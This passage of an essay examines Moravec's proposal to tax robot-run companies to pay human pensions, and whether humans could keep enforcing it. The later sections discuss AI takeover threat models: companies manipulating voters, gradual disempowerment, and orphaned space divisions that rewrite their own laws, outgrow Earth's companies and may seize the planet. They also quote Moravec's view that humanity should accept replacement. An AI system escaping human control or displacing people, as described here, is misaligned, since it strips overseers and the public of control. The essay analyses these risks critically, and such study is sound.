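Their objection is weaker in the future that worried Moravec. They expect the resource share to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. A land tax would therefore raise little at first, but a great deal once robots had made land expensive, which is when people would most need the money.

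Moravec's best example of a society living without much work fits a resource tax better than a corporate tax. He pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had spread their wealth among their citizens within a generation, with foreign workers doing the work that robots would do. That wealth came from oil, and a company cannot move an oilfield to a country with lower taxes.

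### Owning the machines instead

A pension leaves the companies with whoever owns them. The other approach, which Albus took with his trusts, is to make everyone an owner.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib in May 2011 that an economy run by robots would be so productive that a person with only a token amount of property would be rich, and a "slight charitable impulse" among the owners would be enough to support everyone else. He was answering the writer Matt Yglesias, who thought such an economy would be a good case for socialism. Caplan replied that trying to take the robots away would lead their owners to invest less, send their capital abroad or even start a civil war.

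Whether charity would be enough depends on how productive the world becomes. One per cent of present American output, divided equally, is about $970 a person. If output grew thirtyfold, the same one per cent would be about $29,000 a person. One of Caplan's readers objected that the rent on the land needed to keep a person alive would also rise enormously, in which case even $29,000 might not go far.

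Token property also helps only those who have some. In 1993 Moravec wrote that the public already owned most of the country's capital indirectly, through pension funds. But according to figures that Trammell and Patel collected, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022, 42 per cent had no shares at all. The poorer half of the population has about half its wealth in real estate, mostly homes, and an ordinary house would not earn much from a boom in robots.

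Several later proposals would spread ownership before this happens. The labour economist Richard Freeman argued in *Who owns the robots rules the world* that workers should own part of the capital that replaces them, through shares, stock options or a cut of the profits. This is a good plan for people who still have jobs, but a fully automated corporation has no workers to give shares to. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances heavily and add to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every baby.

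Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments buy shares in AI companies through a public fund. If AI disappointed, the fund would earn a modest return, and if AI replaced most workers, the fund would probably grow as revenue from wage taxes fell. But to pay every American $30,000 a year from a 5 per cent return, the fund would need $204 trillion, about six times the country's annual output. At a 20 per cent return, it would need $51 trillion. A government would have to start buying early, while the shares were still cheap, and be able to invest in private companies, which account for 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

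A company that reinvests all its earnings still belongs to its shareholders, and their shares become more valuable as it grows. Moravec's forecast of companies that never pay their owners therefore does not necessarily rule out such a fund, even though the fund would receive no payouts to distribute. Trammell and Patel reason similarly about reinvestment but reach the opposite conclusion from Moravec's, that the people who save the most will end up owning almost everything. Owners would disappear, as Moravec predicted, only if they lost the power to make their companies pay them.

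A public fund with a controlling stake in every company could make them all pay out at the same rate, so that none fell behind the others by paying. For pensioners this would be much the same as Moravec's tax. It would also have the same weakness, because a company outside the fund's control could keep all its earnings and outgrow the rest.

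## Would humans keep the power to enforce the arrangement?

A tax on companies, or a public fund that controls them, works only while people can make the companies comply. Moravec relied on elections for this. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that human voters would shape the tax laws and that their main job would be "protecting their retirement benefits". He saw no precedent or motivation for letting robots vote, and he counted the vote among the very few advantages humans would keep.

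A practical reason for this rule, which Moravec did not give, is that a company can copy a program a million times overnight. If every copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers would win the election.

Moravec applied the rule to people as well. Anyone who wanted to become a robot, or to grow far beyond ordinary human limits, would have to give up the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space. He thought voters might let them leave behind, as a hedge, a copy of themselves altered to prefer staying.

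Voters might well support such a rule at first. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked his undergraduates what kind of future robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were weak, short-lived and lower in status than people, he reported in *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. They also told him that if he became a robot, he should lose all human privileges. But these students had never lived with the kind of robot Moravec described to Platt, "a really nice entity that talks like a person", and people who had kept one for twenty years might want it to have rights.

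### Is it wrong to build willing servants?

Moravec expected "few qualms" about keeping very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. The philosopher Stephen Petersen later defended a similar position in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), arguing that it could be permissible to use robots as intelligent as people for unpaid labour, and even to design them to want to serve.

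*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) makes the strongest objection, which is that if an AI system has moral status (its interests matter for its own sake), designing it to be a willing servant violates its autonomy. Moravec's defence does not answer this objection, because a contented servant can still lack autonomy. Suppose a company engineered a child to grow up wanting only to clean the company's offices. The adult might be happy and turn down every other job. Most people would still think the company had done wrong, because it had decided for its own benefit what someone else would want from life. The cleaner's consent would not justify this, because the company had engineered that too.

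Petersen replied to the comparison with engineered humans that few ethical views can easily explain why even engineering humans would be wrong. It is harder still to explain why engineering a robot would be wrong, because the robot had no earlier wishes for its designer to override.

Moravec could also reply that a program for running a steelworks has no moral status, but this would be hard to reconcile with the rest of his philosophy. In the synopsis of his book, he called future machines "ourselves in more potent form" and wrote that people should "give them every advantage", which seems incompatible with keeping them in bondage.

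Moravec thought humans would have no motive to give robots the vote, but voters who agreed with Bales would have one. They might not ban willing servants outright. *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* argues that the law should permit people to build them even if doing so is wrong. But Moravec's plan needs more than permission, because it would require every company to have software that is glad to obey. A milder design might avoid the problem if machines could obey laws and pay taxes as human citizens do, without wanting to be servants.

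### Companies that study their customers

Moravec expected companies to compete for customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology and using them to manipulate people with "subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". He was writing about people as shoppers, but they would also vote on the companies' taxes.

A company might make a profit of $100 million a year and pay 40 per cent of it in tax. A new product that raised its profit by 5 per cent would be worth $3 million a year after tax, while persuading voters to cut the rate to 30 per cent would be worth $10 million. Persuasion is legal, so the built-in law would not prevent it.

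A general tax cut would also benefit other companies, though. If a thousand equal companies pay the tax and only one pays for the campaign, that company bears the whole cost and gets a thousandth of the benefit. Moravec's antitrust rules would help by making it harder for companies to share the cost. They would help least in the small tribes that he expected to collect much of the tax, where a single company might be the main taxpayer.

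Companies have influenced politics before with much cruder methods than robots. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Lawmakers could forbid robot companies to run political campaigns, but forbidding them to give advice would be harder. Moravec told Platt that a household robot would explain to its owner "why something that you want to do isn't what you should do". Owners would probably ask such a robot how to vote, and its manufacturer would have an interest in the answer.

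*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, gives two reasons to worry less. The first is that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly, so others will copy those who use it well. The second is that everyone could have an AI system that represents their own political interests. The first reason works for addictive entertainment but not for taxes, because if voters wrongly accept a corporate tax cut, everyone's pension falls together and nobody looks worse off than their neighbours. The second would be a real protection, provided that someone other than the taxpaying companies built and checked the AI systems.

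### Voters whose work nobody needs

People could also lose control of government without anyone deceiving them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them to work, pay taxes and fight. They think the second reason may matter more. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Once machines do the work and the fighting, a government loses much less by taking those rights away.

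The argument applies to Moravec's pension. If the state distributes the wealth that machines produce, people depend less on companies but more on the state, which gains economic leverage over them. A government that jails 10,000 striking workers today loses their output and taxes, but if it stopped the pensions of 10,000 protesters in Moravec's economy, at $30,000 a year each, it would save $300 million a year.

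Human police and soldiers can refuse to attack a crowd. Moravec's state would buy these services from robot companies, whose built-in law could require them to refuse illegal orders. They might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts would. But a government able to change that law could remove the requirement before giving such an order.

The best evidence on Moravec's side is that elected governments are usually very reluctant to cut pensions, even though retired people do little paid work. But these countries still need workers, and most of those workers expect to retire, neither of which would be true once everyone was a pensioner.

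*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that humans as a whole would lose power. Its author points out that people would still own the capital and could tax the income of AI systems at more than 50 per cent. If the systems did what their owners wanted, the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have the means and the motive to stay in control. The author guesses that all humans losing power while AI systems are technically under control is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals.

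This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it does little to show that Moravec's pensioners would be secure. His plan needs ordinary voters to be able to force payment. If a few dozen powerful people held the power instead, they might choose to pay pensions at first and later stop.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more helpful objection. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people usually organise against changes that threaten them. They may organise before the technology arrives, because they act on what they expect. Moravec made a similar assumption when he predicted that commoners would vote to change a system run by hereditary capitalists.

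People would have more power to resist while most adults still worked, because they could hold a general strike. Lowering the retirement age in steps therefore has a political advantage, since people could win the pension before they lost the ability to strike. They would later have to defend it without that ability.

### The example of the Gulf states

Moravec admired how the Gulf states shared their oil wealth, and in the 1993 essay he also praised their free health care and education, undemanding government jobs, and some of the highest literacy rates and life expectancies in the world. "Almost everybody is rich there," he told Blair, speaking of Kuwait and the Emirates.

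That description fits the citizens, but foreigners make up most of the population of both countries, and very few of them can become citizens. Moravec's comparison of foreign workers to robots supports one part of his plan by showing that a society can live for decades on the labour of people who have no vote.

But the citizens do not control the money through elections either. Saudis and Emiratis cannot vote their rulers out, and in 2024 the emir of Kuwait suspended the country's elected parliament. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, because their governments get their income from a resource and have little need to tax their people. Kulveit and colleagues draw on 1987 research by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani. Such a government depends less on its citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Citizens also take less part in politics when they pay no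 tax.

The Gulf states show that rulers can be generous to people whose taxes they don't need, but not that those people could insist on it. Gulf rulers also still need human soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to share the money. A ruler with robot forces would not have that reason.

Norway and Alaska are more encouraging examples than the Gulf states. *Our Work Here Is Done* (Westlake, 2014), a collection of essays on the robot economy, lists them among the few places that have handled resource wealth well. Both put oil money into a public fund, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend. Both also had elected governments before the oil money arrived, so a country that introduces Moravec's pension while it is a working democracy may have better prospects than the Gulf comparison suggests. Still, Norwegians and Alaskans continue to work, so neither place shows what happens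 when a government needs nobody's labour. Alaska's governor also vetoed about half of the dividend during a budget crisis in 2016, despite its popularity.

### Companies left behind in space

Moravec expected taxes to push companies into space. Voters would tax large and dangerous facilities heavily, while competition would force companies to do enormous amounts of research. A company could run such facilities and do its research cheaply in space by sending a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where robots would build a laboratory from local materials. The laboratory would send new designs to the parent company on Earth.

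As long as the parent company survived, voters could control the laboratory through it. But some parents would go bankrupt and leave their space divisions running with no one in charge. Moravec called such a division an Ex, a name he also used for people who had given up their human status and left Earth. Its built-in law would seldom apply, and it would rewrite itself without asking human voters. Moravec told Platt that the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

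Whenever a company with a space division fails, it could create another Ex. This is a more serious problem than an occasional malfunction, because Moravec wanted companies to compete, and bankruptcy is a normal result of competition.

The Exes would also grow faster than companies on Earth, which pay taxes and follow more rules. Suppose the Exes start with 1 per cent as much capital as those companies and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the companies grow by 5 per cent. The Exes would have more capital after 35 years. Raising the tax to pay for better pensions would shorten that time, because it would slow the companies' growth and send more of them into space.

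Moravec suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence. Lawmakers could also try to prevent Exes from forming, for instance by making every space division shut down if its parent company disappeared. That might work for a while, but a single division that failed to shut down could reproduce.

He also hoped the Exes would behave well. They would live very long and remember billions of past dealings, so a reputation for honesty would be valuable, and he thought former companies would probably keep much of their corporate law. This is a good reason for Exes to be honest with one another, but a weaker one for them to spare humans, who would have little to offer in trade. Moravec told Platt that the machines in space would eventually want the Earth for their own purposes. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, though he expected the takeover to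 be "swift and painless".

### Why accept a temporary arrangement?

This prospect did not trouble Moravec much. He wrote in the synopsis that the future belongs to "wild" intelligences beyond human control, and that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He regarded the machines as humanity's children and told Platt that they would no more make humanity extinct than a new generation makes its parents extinct. By his own standard, a pension that lasted a few generations would have been enough.

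Joy rejected this standard. He thought it far more likely that robots "would in no sense be our children", and that humanity might be lost. He also doubted that anyone could control them. After a career trying to make software reliable, he believed that "we tend to overestimate our design abilities". That doubt counts heavily against a plan that depends on getting the built-in law right, especially because robots can copy themselves, so one mistake could spread.

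Joy's alternative was relinquishment, or giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. The precedent is less reassuring than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Joy admitted that robotics would be harder to police than weapons because it has so many commercial uses, and that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

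Killheffer (1999), reviewing the book for the magazine Fantasy & Science Fiction, asked why anyone would choose such a future. A long-standing AI enthusiast, he agreed with much of Moravec's reasoning but felt a powerful resistance to it. He wondered whether this was only sentimentality, but leaned towards the view that "no species should accept extinction without a fight". He suggested that people might decide not to build the robots, or might make sure they never took over.

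Moravec had already told Platt that nobody would be forced to accept these machines. People would buy a cleaning robot because they wanted one, then a robot that learns, then one that seems conscious. But each buyer would be deciding only whether to own a robot, not whether machines should replace humanity, and one buyer's refusal would not prevent that replacement. Moravec came close to admitting this in the same interview, when he said that progress "is inflicted on people" and compared himself to a mosquito pushing at a rolling boulder.

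### Could law outlast human control?

Hanson's post gives a reason to think people could live safely among far more capable machines without controlling them. He compared them to someone choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly want low prices and neighbours who are law-abiding enough to respect their property, and care much less whether those neighbours share their values. Hanson argued that humans could prosper for a long time if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people.

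The machines would have their own reason to uphold such a law. A robot company that owns a small mine relies on the same property rules as a person who owns a house. If larger companies could take the house because its owner was weak, they might take the mine next. The mining company would therefore protect itself partly by protecting human owners, even if nobody had built it to care about humans.

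Scott Alexander had a similar hope in *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex about companies with robot workers, managers and investors. He thought governments would find these companies nearly impossible to regulate. His most hopeful suggestion was that the companies would set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth, though he was not sure it would protect people.

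His doubt is reasonable, because a society can have dependable law for some people and none for others. In the nineteenth century, American courts enforced contracts and property rights among citizens while the government took land from Native Americans. Machines could likewise agree to respect one another's property but not that of humans. Hanson's argument works best if the same registers and courts handle everyone's property, because then no one could exclude humans without unsettling machines' claims too. One of his readers added that the law would have to prevent centralized power, since a single dominant company would have no equals and so would not need a law to govern dealings with them.

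Even if the law lasted, it might not protect the pension. Hanson was writing about property, which companies also own and want to protect. They could keep respecting one another's property but stop paying for pensions. People who owned land or shares, as in Albus's plan, would be safer under Hanson's law than people who had only a pension.
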